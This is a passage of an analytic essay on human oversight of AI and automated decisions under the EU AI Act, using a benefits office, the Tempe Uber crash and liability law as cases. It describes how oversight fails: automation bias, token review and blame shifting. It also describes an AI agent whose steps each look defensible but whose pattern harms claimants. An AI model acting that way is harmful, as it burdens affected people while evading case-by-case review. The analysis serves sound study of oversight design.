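Many local authorities lack the staff to run a trial. The provider could run one for all its customers, but the advising trial suggests that the results may not transfer from one office to another. Laux and Ruschemeier think the "gold standard" could be to test every oversight arrangement for automation bias, but they doubt that legislators or standards bodies would require this for all high-risk systems. They suggest a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists, as a cheaper alternative.

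Tests also need an agreed measure of success, which is harder to find for fairness than for physical safety. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers a selection fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. The system chooses four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection fails the provider's threshold, although choosing one more woman would have made the rates equal. An overseer might reasonably judge the selection fair, and she has to consider EU discrimination law, which does not adopt that threshold. An experiment that counted her decision as a missed error would measure her agreement with the provider.

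These objections are reasons not to require a full experiment in every office, but they are weaker for a national authority that decides hundreds of thousands of claims. Such an authority can spread the cost over many decisions, and an undetected failure there would affect many more people.

### Setting limits for AI agents in advance

Baum and colleagues argue that reviewing an AI agent's steps one at a time would miss harm that appears only in the pattern of those steps. In their example, an agent manages an academic's calendar and has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week most of those meetings are with her students, who tend to ask at short notice. Suppose the benefits office buys an agent that writes to employers, requests documents, sets deadlines and closes claims when nobody replies. It might similarly have a defensible reason for every claim it closes and still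 mostly close the claims of people whose employers are slow to answer letters.

Under anticipatory oversight, the office would write what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda before the agent starts. The agenda would state the agent's purpose, what it may and may not do, which values it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a case to a person. For example, the agenda might allow the agent to request payslips but not to close a claim, and require it to alert a caseworker whenever income records conflict. Staff would then inspect what the agent had done, revise the agenda and repeat the process.

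Baum and colleagues argue that this is compatible with Article 14. The article requires that people can oversee a system while it is in use, and Baum and colleagues count the instructions before each run and the inspection after it as part of that use. They want people to be able to express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's record against the agenda, and change the agenda in ways that alter the agent's behaviour. They match these demands to the Act's requirements that overseers can monitor the system, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They match nothing to the requirement on automation bias, although someone who reads hundreds of tidy activity logs seems quite prone to it.

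Advance limits alone probably would not satisfy Article 14, because the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output "in any particular situation" and an agenda covers only situations that somebody foresaw. The limits have a better chance when combined with a working stop function and triggers that bring in a caseworker before a serious step. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system can become its provider, with all of a provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether writing an agenda could make the office a provider in this way.

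They also concede that a documented agenda and regular inspections can create an illusion of control. An office could have both without ever changing what the agent does. Inspection also takes sustained attention, which caseworkers already lack with simpler systems. Baum and colleagues think the record of deployed agents suggests that current technology does not yet meet their three demands. They conclude that if effective oversight of a high-risk agent depends on meeting these demands, organisations should not deploy the agent until they can meet them.

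## What does a human protect when the decision gets no better?

Suppose the benefits office tests its caseworkers and finds that they introduce as many errors as they correct. If only the quality of the decisions mattered, the office could drop the review and save the money. People who value oversight for process-oriented reasons would object on several grounds. Most of their arguments require a caseworker who can change the decision, though the argument from democracy may not require a caseworker at all.

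### Someone who can respond

Many people want to speak to whoever decides about them, even if it won't change the decision. The usual explanation is that people need to justify what they have done, and that denying them the chance hurts their self-respect. The woman with the late wages may want to say that she did not lie about her income, whether or not the office believes her.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that the interest in taking part can support a right to a human decision. He considers American criminal trials, where that interest should be strongest. Most defendants speak through a lawyer, and the Constitution protects their choice of lawyer. Huq infers that the law values the free choice of a representative more than personal participation. But the lawyer still addresses a judge or jury who might change their minds. The example shows that claimants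 need not speak for themselves, but it doesn't settle whether somebody has to listen.

She may also want to supply a missing fact or ask for an exception. Software could take the missing fact from an employer's letter and reassess her claim. An exception is harder, because somebody has to decide whether a reason that no one anticipated should count. The case for a human listener is therefore strongest when a claimant asks for something the rules do not provide.

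### Reasons from someone who holds them

If one program refuses a claim and another drafts a plausible justification, the refusal letter can contain reasons that nobody held. A person who decides a claim can give their grounds and answer questions about them. The legal scholar Courtney Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, calls what people want here an "aligned explanation", in which the reasons that justify a decision are also the reasons that produced it.

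It is doubtful whether humans provide this. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022) suggest in *The Human Black-Box* that people wrongly believe they understand human decisions better than algorithmic ones. Huq adds that the state often gives no reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

Cox's objection applies even to conscientious officials who know their own reasons. It concerns "normative uncertainty", which is uncertainty about what one ought to do rather than about the facts. Suppose a caseworker knows all the facts about the late wages but is unsure whether it is fair to count money in the month it arrives or the month the claimant earned it. He leans slightly towards the month it arrives, which would mean a refusal. He approves the claim anyway, because a wrongful refusal would be much worse than a wrongful approval. His letter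 will probably defend counting the money in the month it was earned as if he had been sure of it, and won't mention the doubt that led him to approve. Cox argues that judges' opinions often differ from their actual reasons in this way, even when those reasons are good.

One can still make the weaker claim that the claimant can question a caseworker afterwards and the caseworker can reconsider. Even that claim fails if the caseworker merely passes on the system's reasons, because he then knows no more than the letter contains.

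### A person and not only a case

Another argument is that judging someone by her resemblance to past cases fails to treat her as an individual, even if the judgment is accurate. Koulu cites the legal philosopher Mireille Hildebrandt, who wants the law to protect what is "incomputable" about individual persons. Solove and Matsumi (2024) make the related argument that automated systems often rely too heavily on quantifiable data and leave out qualitative data, which changes the nature of the decision. A system may assess "income consistency" well without assessing whether the claimant was honest.

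Huq replies that a human decision can be less dignified than a machine's, in a passage that the legal scholar Cary Coglianese quotes at length in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. In a welfare office, an official may rank a claimant in a hurry, discuss her failings in front of her, or act against her out of dislike. Huq thinks an impersonal system might protect her dignity better by sparing her this scrutiny. He also distrusts the word "dignity", which US Supreme Court justices have used in five different senses.

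Claimants probably differ on whether they would rather deal with a person or a form. A woman whose income fell because she left a violent husband may prefer to enter that in a form, while another would find the form humiliating. If so, respect for persons is a better reason to let claimants choose than to require a human in every case. The White House's 2022 "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" similarly proposed that people be able to opt out of automated systems in favour of a human "where appropriate".

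### Officials who keep using their judgment

An office might also want caseworkers to keep deciding claims so that they keep their skill at it, since an official who has not weighed a hard case for years may no longer recognise one. Rules written in advance do not cover every situation, and somebody has to be practised at handling the rest. Cox suggests that the point of adjudication may be to confront hard cases, whereas a self-driving car should avoid them.

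However, if caseworkers make more mistakes than the software, the people they wrongly refuse lose money so that staff can stay in practice. The office could have staff decide old or invented cases instead, much as pilots train in simulators. This might preserve their skill, but perhaps not their sense of responsibility, since nobody's income would depend on their decisions. In any case, approving recommendations all day exercises very little judgment, so the argument doesn't support requiring a routine signature.

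### Democratic legitimacy

Koulu finds that legal scholars often treat human agency as indispensable to legitimate decision-making without explaining why at length. In one of the clearer statements she cites, the philosopher John Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let humans take part in it and understand it. By that standard, decisions that nobody can follow or take part in would lack legitimacy even if they were usually right.

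Danaher's condition leaves open which humans must take part. The caseworker is unelected and exercises the state's power over the claimant, and being human does not give them the same interests. Citizens might participate more effectively through the democratic review that Green proposes before adoption, and by reading audits of how well the software works. A claimant could reply that a public vote does not help her understand why she was refused, but that is an objection to the lack of an explanation, which belongs to the earlier argument about reasons.

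### A caseworker who only seems to decide

All of these arguments assume the human is actually involved. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) asks what happens when a human only appears to be involved. It uses "in the loop" more broadly than Baum and Laux do, to mean anyone with meaningful influence over particular cases, including a person with a veto. Its four combinations of actual and apparent involvement are as follows.

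| | A human has real influence | No human has real influence |
|---|---|---|
| **A human appears to be involved** | *Manifest humanity*: a doctor uses a scanner to help her reach a diagnosis | *Skeuomorphic humanity*: a clerk announces results he cannot change |
| **The process appears automated** | *Faux automation*: hidden workers transcribe receipts for an app that seems to read them itself | *Full automation*: a lottery draw |

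A skeuomorph is a design feature left over from an older version that needed it, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. A person can be one too. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues describe a clerk at an American vehicle registration office who rejects a digital insurance card because the rules require paper, and who has no authority to make an exception. His presence suggests that a good argument might persuade him, so people appeal to him even though he cannot help, and they may not look for someone who can.

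In the opposite mismatch, users who think a social media platform removes posts automatically blame the software for human reviewers' mistakes. Some systems combine both mismatches. Google's telephone assistant Duplex at first did not tell the people it called that they were talking to a machine. Google later acknowledged that humans had started about 25% of the calls and had stepped in during about 15% of those the automated system started.

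Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also argue that token human review can weaken democratic oversight. If every refusal letter carries a caseworker's name, voters may never consider whether they want software to refuse benefits. Because token review makes it harder for the public to decide that question, the argument from legitimacy counts against it.

Appearances can matter in themselves. Judges must step aside when they merely seem biased, because public confidence matters too, and many people think a doctor should deliver a grave prognosis in person even if a machine produced it. The benefits office could employ someone to explain refusals and comfort people without deceiving them, provided it told them that this employee could not reverse the decision and who could.

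### A right to a better decision

Given his objections to the separate arguments, Huq sees no moral principle that supports a general right to a human decision. He thinks the proper limits on automation are practical and technical, and that people should have a right, enforceable in court, to what he calls a "well-calibrated" machine decision. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that about 10% of the claims it gives a 10% chance of being fraudulent are fraudulent. Huq uses the term more broadly to include due process, privacy and equality.

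This right does not guarantee a correct decision, because every decision-maker errs. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. In his example, an algorithm grades students, and if the parents who object are mostly wealthy people whose children deserved their low grades, human reviewers may wrongly raise those grades. Suppose 100 parents appeal and only ten of the grades are wrong. If reviewers correct eight of the ten but also raise 18 of the 90 accurate grades, the number of errors rises from ten to 20, and the 18 new errors all favour families who complained. Huq therefore wants review to focus on how the tool performs overall and how to improve it.

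In the benefits office, such a right might oblige the agency to correct the software's treatment of late wages for everybody. That would do more good than one successful appeal. The right would be less useful to the woman whose claim the office has already refused, because she wants her money and an audit of the system may take months. Huq's example is as much a reason to make appeals more accurate and easier for poorer people to use as it is a reason to rely on them less.

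Coglianese supports Huq's position and expects the public to move toward it. He points out that people already wait years for some administrative decisions, and that overloaded officials often treat them coldly. He also cites eBay's automated dispute-resolution tool, whose users are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never had a dispute. But eBay's customers can shop elsewhere and usually have less at stake than a month's rent. Coglianese thinks people may eventually demand a right to a machine decision where the machine does better. He and Huq accept that machines may be worse at fundamental choices between values.

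### A duty to automate

The American legal scholar Orly Lobel (2024) argues in *Automation Rights* that where AI outperforms people, individuals should now have a right to demand it, organisations should have a duty to use it, and the law should sometimes prohibit human intervention. She finds hundreds of proposals to restrict AI and almost none to require it, and attributes the imbalance partly to status quo bias and to people's inflated view of their own performance.

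Lobel asks lawmakers to compare humans and machines on six matters: performance, scale and access, explainability, ease of tracing failures, prospects for improvement, and liability. Her best precedent comes from aviation, where aircraft may fly with only 1,000 feet of vertical separation if their instruments are accurate enough and the autopilot is in control. She also defends the California governor's 2023 and 2024 vetoes of bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks. If operators who take the wheel cause more crashes than they prevent, requiring them leads to more deaths.

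This argument is strong where the aim is physical safety and the evidence is good, since few passengers would accept a higher risk of death for the sake of a human driver's judgment. Lobel's other examples are less convincing. The aviation rule takes one task from pilots but leaves them in charge of the flight. Her evidence from child welfare concerns tools that assist caseworkers, so it does not show that an agency should remove the caseworkers. She also claims that risk scores such as COMPAS, which American courts use to predict reoffending, reduce racial bias overall, but Koulu cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that COMPAS systematically gave racialised defendants higher scores than white defendants.

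Lobel's comparison can account for explanations but not for whether claimants get a hearing. A regulator who used her six criteria could therefore decide to make the benefits office automate without considering whether claimants would lose anything.

### Who knows what "better" means?

Solove and Matsumi reply that machines decide in a fundamentally different way from humans, rather than making the same decisions with fewer mistakes. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. However, they think human and machine decision-making combine badly, so their reply supports leaving some decisions to people more than it supports adding a human reviewer to automated decisions.

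It has since become harder to say whether machines are capable of moral judgment. As Cox notes, they have only recently become able to imitate moral reasoning, and arguments that relied on their inability to do so now look vulnerable. Her reply to Huq and Coglianese would apply even to a very capable machine. She argues that a right to a "better" decision assumes somebody knows what better is, and that people who don't know can't solve the problem by building a chosen objective into the system.

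In the case of the late wages, suppose the office is 60% confident that it should count income when it arrives, and so refuse the claim, and 40% confident that it should count income when the claimant earned it, and so approve it. A mistaken approval would be a minor wrong, with a weight of 1, and a mistaken refusal would be a serious wrong, with a weight of 10.

- Expected wrong from refusing: 0.4 × 10 = 4
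- Expected wrong from approving: 0.6 × 1 = 0.6

An office that adopts the likelier view will program the system to refuse, although refusal carries far more moral risk. Cox objects that picking a view in this way ignores the stakes. She adds that it violates "dominance", the principle that one should choose an option that is at least as good on every view and better on one. If the two options were equally good on the likelier view but approval were better on the other, an office that considered only the likelier view would have no reason to prefer approval.

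The office could instead program the weighted calculation, if it could agree on weights that make the two wrongs comparable. Cox argues against fixing a simple objective in advance, not against machines as such. She notes that engineers are developing systems that treat their objectives as uncertain, and she thinks machines could help people make normative judgments. She thinks the important question is whether to settle a moral doubt with one rule for all cases or case by case. She has no general answer, but thinks a broad rule probably suits self-driving cars, which have no time to deliberate. If adjudication should work through hard cases as they arise, a benefits office has some reason to leave difficult claims to people even when software handles the rest well.

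### Does a human make people trust the system?

People are more willing to accept AI when a human is involved. *Human oversight of AI*, a research overview in the psychology magazine In-Mind, describes the evidence for this as strong but the evidence that oversight reduces risk as limited. It covers both people affected by AI decisions and members of the public who imagine such decisions. It gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't establish how much human involvement increases acceptance. People may also respond differently to AI in a hospital when they are ill than they say they would when imagining it.

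The reasons for this preference closely match the goals of oversight. People expect a human to catch mistakes, consider individual circumstances, show empathy, explain the result, be open to persuasion and answer for what goes wrong. Even a human whose role is only symbolic can make the process feel familiar.

Critics see the same preference as a harmful prejudice. Woods, in *Robophobia*, argues that people routinely prefer worse-performing humans to better-performing machines on the roads and in courts, hospitals and the military. Lobel cites experiments in which patients gave up better health care to have a human decide, and believes that laws requiring a human to have the final say may reinforce irrational fears. But a patient who accepts a less accurate diagnosis in return for a conversation with a doctor is not obviously irrational if she understands how much accuracy she is giving up.

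Oversight can also mislead people by reassuring them without reducing risk. In-Mind describes two hypothetical hospitals that use the same AI, "DocBot", to plan treatment. One follows its plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. If the doctors approve everything, the plans are equally good at both hospitals, but patients are likely to trust the second one more. This unwarranted trust may lead them to skip a second opinion, or to assume that a doctor can explain a plan she does not understand. In the benefits office, a claimant who believes that a person checked her file may not appeal. The EDPS considers it unlikely that just including a human will prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes, so such misplaced trust could be common.

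The mistake also affects which systems organisations adopt. The AI Act aims to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI, but a human overseer who makes a system acceptable promotes its adoption whether or not it deserves trust. In-Mind criticises the Act for focusing almost entirely on risk, where the evidence for oversight is weak, and neglecting benefits such as transparency and the ability to contest a decision.

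Whether people should trust the human depends on what they trust the human to do. The caseworker who phones every claimant but never spots an error deserves their trust as a listener, but not as a safeguard. The office could tell claimants in writing that a caseworker will hear their account but that nobody has checked the system's calculations. Some claimants would find this alarming and would have good reason to ask for a check.

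### Is a hearing worth anything if the result stays the same?

A hearing can also improve the decision, as when it reveals the late wages, so it is hard to tell whether people value the hearing for itself. One way to find out is to imagine software that never makes a mistake. If the office would still owe her a hearing, the hearing has value apart from the result.

Many people would say that it does, but the example also removes much of the point of the conversation, because she would be giving her account to someone who could never have a reason to act on it. He could still listen kindly, and that may comfort her, but a friend could do the same. A hearing by an official seems to require that what she says could affect the decision, even if it does not. That is why a hearing before the clerk with no authority seems like a sham, while one before a judge who listens carefully and then rules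 against someone does not.

Process-oriented goals therefore don't depend on whether the result changes in a particular case, though they depend partly on whether it could. In practice, a reviewer who has the power to make a hearing genuine can also override a correct recommendation. In the earlier example of a system with a 5% error rate, the caseworkers' review added eight or nine wrong decisions a month. Someone who values hearings for their own sake has to say whether they are worth the additional errors, and the people who receive those wrong decisions may disagree.

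The office could reduce that harm by limiting how a hearing affects the result. The caseworker who hears the claimant could correct her wage record and have the system reassess her claim, but would need a colleague's agreement to depart from the recommendation for any other reason. The claimant's account could still change the decision, and a caseworker's hunch would do less damage. But a claimant with accurate records who asks for an exception would have to persuade two people instead of one.

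## Does an oversight rule make the right party answer for harm?

A caseworker who corrects no errors and gives nobody a hearing could still be useful if his name on a refusal letter meant that somebody answered for a wrong decision. Oversight rules do not reliably achieve this. They make it easy to find a person to blame, but they seldom settle who must explain the decision or pay for the harm, and the person blamed may have had little control over the system.

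### Explaining, taking the blame and paying

Suppose the woman with the late wages loses her flat because the office wrongly refused her claim. She may want an explanation, discipline or prosecution for whoever was at fault, and compensation. Each of these could fall to a different party. The office might explain the refusal and a newspaper might name the caseworker who signed it, while she bears the loss herself.

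Under Article 86 of the AI Act, the benefits office may owe her an explanation. The Act allows fines against the software company or the office but not against an employed caseworker, and member states decide how far fines apply to public bodies such as the office. A fine wouldn't compensate her. A rule that a caseworker must sign every refusal does even less to settle who should answer for the harm. It records who approved the letter, and anyone looking for someone to blame will probably start with that caseworker.

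The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named this risk the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the human closest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having had limited control over it, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues add in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) that a faulty system may stay in use as a result. The term does not apply to people who deserve the blame, such as a caseworker who refuses claims out of spite, even if the software is also bad.

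### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was alone in the car. The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States but does not assign legal fault.

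The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 350 feet away. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to expect pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. To avoid violent braking on false alarms, Uber had programmed it to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the driver took over, but it did not alert the driver when the wait began. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car travelled about 12 feet in that time. The software then planned only a gradual slowdown, because Uber had designed it not to brake hard if it could no longer avoid a crash. Vasquez turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car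 hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Vasquez could have steered or braked at any time without waiting for an alarm, and Uber's procedures told her to watch the road with her hands near the wheel. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving, including most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and it named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

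But she had no say in several decisions that made the crash more likely. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it took control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming perfect sensors, and found that its braking avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people per car to one. Uber also recorded its drivers on camera but rarely checked the footage. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. The others included Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak control of automated-vehicle tests.

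In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, according to WAMC (2019). The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that she sent the case back to Phoenix-area prosecutors to decide whether to bring charges. In 2020 they charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*.

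The driver therefore took the criminal blame, while the company settled the family's claim. Chiodo and colleagues write that both criminal and civil liability fell on Vasquez and that the law did not hold Uber accountable at all. That is hard to reconcile with the settlement, although a settlement is not a court finding of liability. The explanation of the crash came from a public investigation that had access to Uber's data. The human in the car did little to help explain it, since Vasquez told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's records showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. US law also bars the use of the NTSB's report as evidence in a civil action for damages, so the family could not have relied on the best explanation of the crash in court.

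The Tempe crash is an imperfect example of a moral crumple zone, because Vasquez ignored her instructions and could probably have saved Herzberg's life. It fits better in that nobody else faced charges, including the people who chose the one-second delay and removed the second driver.

### How a rule can shift blame

Green argues that oversight rules encourage this outcome in two steps. First, they make a doubtful system look safe enough to adopt. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS risk scores in sentencing, provided that judges kept their discretion and received a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld defendant Eric Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. Courts have no reason to use scores that may not change sentences, and if the scores may change them, judges' discretion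 does not resolve the court's doubts about the scores' accuracy.

In the second step, the staff who use the system take the blame when it fails. Agencies can praise an algorithm as better than human judgment and then, when critics object, describe it as merely advice that a human reviews. Green reports that Austria's public employment service promoted its algorithm for assessing job seekers as objective and precise, but also defended it as a "second opinion".

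Green's clearest example is from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a wrong facial-recognition match. The three companies that produced the system blamed the officers who used it. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The force disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they decided to put the system into use.

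These examples show how leaders can shift blame, but not how often they do it or how much an oversight rule contributes. Organisations blamed junior staff long before anyone wrote such rules. A rule adds a formal duty that leaders can accuse somebody of neglecting. Green thinks this would weaken leaders' accountability even if human oversight worked well. That is less convincing, since an agency that gave its reviewers enough time and training could fairly blame one who did not read the files.

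Legislators may write such rules because of what *Humans in the Loop* calls the "MABA-MABA trap". The name comes from engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A legislator who sees that software handles unusual cases badly and people handle them well requires a human overseer, expecting to get the strengths of both. But combining them creates new problems. Uber relied on a human driver because its software handled emergencies poorly, but drivers become inattentive when a car drives itself well for long stretches.

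Crootof and colleagues want regulators to address the technology, the people and the organisation together, and point to the rules for railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices as models. They also complain that rules rarely state the human's role, which matters for accountability because different roles need different people. Someone who catches errors needs time with each file, while someone who answers for the system needs authority over how the office uses it. If a rule does not specify the role, the caseworker may end up answering for choices that only his director could make.

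### When responsibility makes systems safer

The main reply to Green is that responsibility can make people careful before anything goes wrong. A director who knows she will have to answer for wrongful refusals may test the software properly or decide not to buy it. This is plausible, but it depends on whether the person or organisation held responsible can do anything about the cause of the harm.

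For example, suppose a second reviewer would cost the benefits office €4,000 a month and prevent 20 wrongful refusals in that time, each of which costs a claimant €500. She would prevent €10,000 of harm a month. If the office had to compensate every claimant, hiring her would save it €6,000 a month. If only three of the 20 claimants obtained compensation, hiring her would save the office just €1,500 in payments, so leaving the post empty would be cheaper.

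Now suppose the caseworker has to pay instead. He cannot hire a second reviewer, give himself more time or redesign the screen. He can protect himself by approving every doubtful claim, since nobody sues over an approval, but this moves the cost to the public. He also could not afford €10,000 a month, and threatening him with more than he owns would not make him any more careful.

Making a party pay for harm therefore deters careless deployment best when that party controls the system's design, the staffing and the time allowed for review. Different organisations may control these. The office sets the workload and the software company designs the interface, so making the office pay for harm caused by a confusing interface helps only if it can recover the money from the company or buy from someone else. The threat of having to pay is also weak unless victims can find out about the harm and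 prove it.

Uber's conduct after the crash is consistent with this. According to the NTSB, it put a second person back in the car, monitored drivers' attention in real time and made the Volvo's emergency braking available during tests. Prosecuting Vasquez might persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but no safety driver could have made those changes. Eight days after the crash, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests in the state, which put pressure on the company. It isn't possible to tell how much of the improvement came from the suspension, the investigation, the prospect of paying damages or the shock of a death.

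### Three legal positions for the overseer

How much a named human controls depends partly on the role the law gives that person. In *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* (automated decision-making), Goldenfein objects that most research treats oversight as one general thing. He distinguishes rules that call for a final decision-maker, a system operator or a supply-chain input. Each creates a different relationship between the overseer and the organisation that controls the automation, with different consequences for accountability.

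A benefits office that uses AI software could make a caseworker the final decision-maker, who decides claims in his own name. The claimant can ask him for reasons and appeal against his decision, and his superiors can discipline him. This makes the same person responsible for explaining the decision and taking the blame for it, but it may credit him with a judgment that came largely from the software.

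An employee who watches the software decide is closer to a system operator, as Vasquez was. After a failure, investigators would probably ask whether she followed her instructions and paid attention. That makes it easy to fault her and overlook whoever decided that one person could watch 1,000 claims a month.

The office might also buy its recommendations from a company that pays contractors to check doubtful files. The office would then be buying human review much as it buys data storage, which seems to be the idea behind the term "supply-chain input". The contractor answers to the company, which answers to the office. The office can say that it paid for a check, but the claimant may never learn that the contractor exists, so she has nobody to question.

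Goldenfein argues that organisations use oversight rules as a management tool to balance legal compliance and efficiency against the distribution of liability. If he is right, a law that requires only "a human" lets the organisation choose where to place that person, and it may choose the position that leaves it least liable.

### Can one both understand a decision and say who caused it?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that explaining a decision and attributing responsibility for it pull in opposite directions. They describe human involvement with a concept from computability theory, the mathematical study of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate. An "oracle machine" follows fixed steps but can pause to put a question to an outside source, which here is a person. The model treats the person as a fixed source of answers, though not necessarily correct ones. A question is "real" only if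 different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. This gives three arrangements:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real questions, and the person can only stop it or let it finish.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks one real question at the end, and the person's answer is the output.
- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks several real questions and does further calculations between them.

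In the benefits office, a caseworker might be able only to block a letter, or he might choose between approval and refusal once the software has finished. Under involved interaction, he might answer the software's questions about whether two months' wages arrived together, whether the employer has confirmed this, and which month the money belongs to. The questions show which facts the software is using, so the process is easier to explain. But if the claim is still wrongly refused, it is harder to tell whether one of his answers or one of the software's calculations caused the error. With a single choice at the end, responsibility is easier to trace, but nobody can see how the software reached its recommendation.

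Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but they argue for it in prose and do not derive it from the model, which does not define explainability or responsibility. If the office had recorded all the answers, it might avoid the trade-off by rerunning the software with one answer changed to see whether the refusal became an approval. This would not always work, because two wrong answers might each have been enough to cause the refusal, and later questions might depend on earlier answers.

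The trade-off also matters much more for blame than for payment. If the law made the office liable for the whole process, the claimant would not have to show which step went wrong. Chiodo and colleagues look for a solution in British cases about workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had exposed them to it. Nobody could prove whose asbestos had caused the disease, so in 2006 the House of Lords made each employer liable in proportion to the exposure it had caused. Later that year, Parliament passed the Compensation Act, which let mesothelioma victims recover full compensation from any one liable employer. Parliament's rule suits a benefits claimant better, since she should not have to work out how much the software company and the office each contributed to the refusal of her claim.

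### Can a contract prove that oversight is real?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, preprint, September 2026) considers a penalty that the parties agree in a contract rather than a fine from a regulator. Clients who buy AI-assisted work cannot tell from a good result whether it involved a person capable of catching a bad one. That capability also tends to fade when the AI rarely fails. A supplier with effective oversight could make its claim of oversight credible by promising a large payment if the work fails, because a supplier without effective oversight would expect to pay out more often.

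For work worth *v*, let *θ* be the probability that the client can establish a failure when one occurs. Let *K* be the money the supplier can actually pay, and *m* the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce. The promised payment *L* then has to satisfy

*v/θ ≤ L ≤ min(K, m·v)*

If the work is worth €100,000 and the client can establish only half of all failures, the supplier has to promise at least €200,000 for the client to expect full compensation. Courts will not enforce that promise if they allow no more than the actual loss (*m* = 1), and it is not credible if the supplier has only €150,000. Bauer adds that *θ* falls when the checker relies on the same underlying AI model that produced the work, since both may make the same mistakes. The trade-off Chiodo and colleagues describe could reduce *θ* further. If many exchanges between caseworker and software make it harder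 to prove that the software failed, the supplier has to promise more.

Bauer's main claim is that *m* depends on the market it governs. Since 2015, English courts have struck down an agreed penalty only if it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the party it protects. Bauer assumes that a court could count real human back-up as such an interest, but only if it sees a market where promises of this kind work. If courts enforce only compensation, suppliers cannot prove their oversight is real, so courts see no interest to protect and continue to enforce only compensation. A rule that enforces more than compensation can also sustain itself under some conditions. But if insurers withdraw enough cover for long enough, *K* falls, the market can return to compensation only, and restoring the cover may not reverse this.

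This argument depends on its assumptions and is not evidence of how courts behave. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose the model's values to fit legal sources rather than estimating them from data, and knows of no court that has recognised such an interest. Software has checked part of the mathematics, but that does not make the assumptions more likely to be true. The practical loss may also be small, because the parties could draft the payment as a main term of the contract, to which the rule on penalties does not apply. The money would also go to the client, so the benefits office could collect €200,000 from its software supplier without owing the claimant any of it.

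### What EU liability law leaves open

The claimant has no contract with the software company, so she depends on general liability law. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people prove claims about harm from AI. Bauer notes that the Commission withdrew the proposal from its work programme in February 2025 and plans no successor. Wilson and colleagues point out that the proposal excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that they had a "human in the loop". The withdrawal removed that incentive, but also the help that the directive would have given claimants.

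National law therefore still largely decides whether she can sue over careless oversight and what she has to prove. Causation could be a serious obstacle. Suppose properly trained caseworkers with enough time would have prevented 40 of every 100 wrongful refusals, while the office's rushed staff prevent none. If a court asks each claimant to show that better oversight would more likely than not have prevented her refusal, all 100 could lose unless they have further evidence about their own files.

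The revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, helps with some of these problems. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it treats software as a product. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link in some circumstances, including where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

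The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data that the victim does not use professionally. It would therefore cover a pedestrian injured by a defective self-driving car. The manufacturer could not reduce the compensation it owed her by arguing that an inattentive safety driver overseeing the car had contributed to the crash, although the pedestrian's own carelessness could reduce it.

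The directive does much less for the woman with the late wages, because it does not create liability for purely financial loss or discrimination alone. She could not use it to recover her benefits or the cost of losing her flat. An appeal might get her the unpaid benefits. For the rest, she would have to show that a breach of the GDPR caused her loss, or rely on her country's rules on when public bodies must pay for their mistakes.

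## How does each goal change what counts as compliance?

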